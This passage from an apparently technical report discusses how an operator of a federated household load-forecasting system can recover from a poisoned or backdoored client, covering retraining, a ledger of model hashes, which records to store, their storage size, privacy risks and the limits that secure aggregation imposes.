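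These federated tests used images, text, shopping records and phone sensors. For load forecasting, *Privacy Preservation through Practical Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a 2024 method that removes the effect of harmful training data while limiting the loss of forecast accuracy, but it works on data rather than on a client's updates. Most household forecasting models are small, and Sievers and colleagues needed only three rounds to train theirs, so retraining from scratch without the attacker is probably the best choice for such systems. Before releasing the new model, the operator should repeat the hourly tests and make sure clients discard any personalised copies of the poisoned one.

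### What a ledger contributes, and what else to store

A ledger of model hashes can confirm that a stored copy is the version clients used in a given round, so an intruder can't plant a poisoned model in the backups and pass it off as clean. Signed entries also show in which rounds the suspect's key was used, which narrows the search for the first bad round. Because a model can't be rebuilt from its hash, the copies themselves have to be stored elsewhere, along with everything else needed for recovery.

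| Stored item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every global model, or regular copies | Finding the first bad round and going back |
| Each client's update and its weight in the average | Recalculating averages, tracing the attacker, correcting old updates |
| Program version, settings and random choices | Repeating the training |
| Screening scores and decisions | Finding other clients that behaved in the same way |
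| Errors by hour and season | Dating a backdoor |
| Device model and software version | Finding other devices with the same flaw |

Storage can be a problem for large models. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 GB to store the updates from one run on handwritten digits. For a forecasting network with 1,554 weights, the size estimated earlier for Antal and colleagues' system, each update takes up about 6 kB. The updates from 1,000 clients over 100 rounds would take up only about 0.6 GB.

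Privacy is the harder problem, because individual updates can reveal readings. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stored updates create an extra risk if someone breaks into the server after training. The operator can encrypt them, keep the key elsewhere and delete them after a fixed period. That period should be at least a year if the operator wants to trace a backdoor that acts in only one season.

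With secure aggregation, the server can store only sums of the clients' updates. A total of 10.00 from ten clients could mean that one sent 5.50 or that five sent 1.50, so no later analysis of the sum can identify the attacker. The operator can return to an earlier model, but has to retrain with the attacker still enrolled. FedRecover and FAUN can't be used here because both need individual updates.

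To get around this, each client could sign a commitment to its hidden update and record it on the ledger. After an attack, an investigator could ask the clients to reveal their updates for the suspicious round and check them against the commitments. Honest clients would lose some privacy for that round, and a client that refused would become a suspect.
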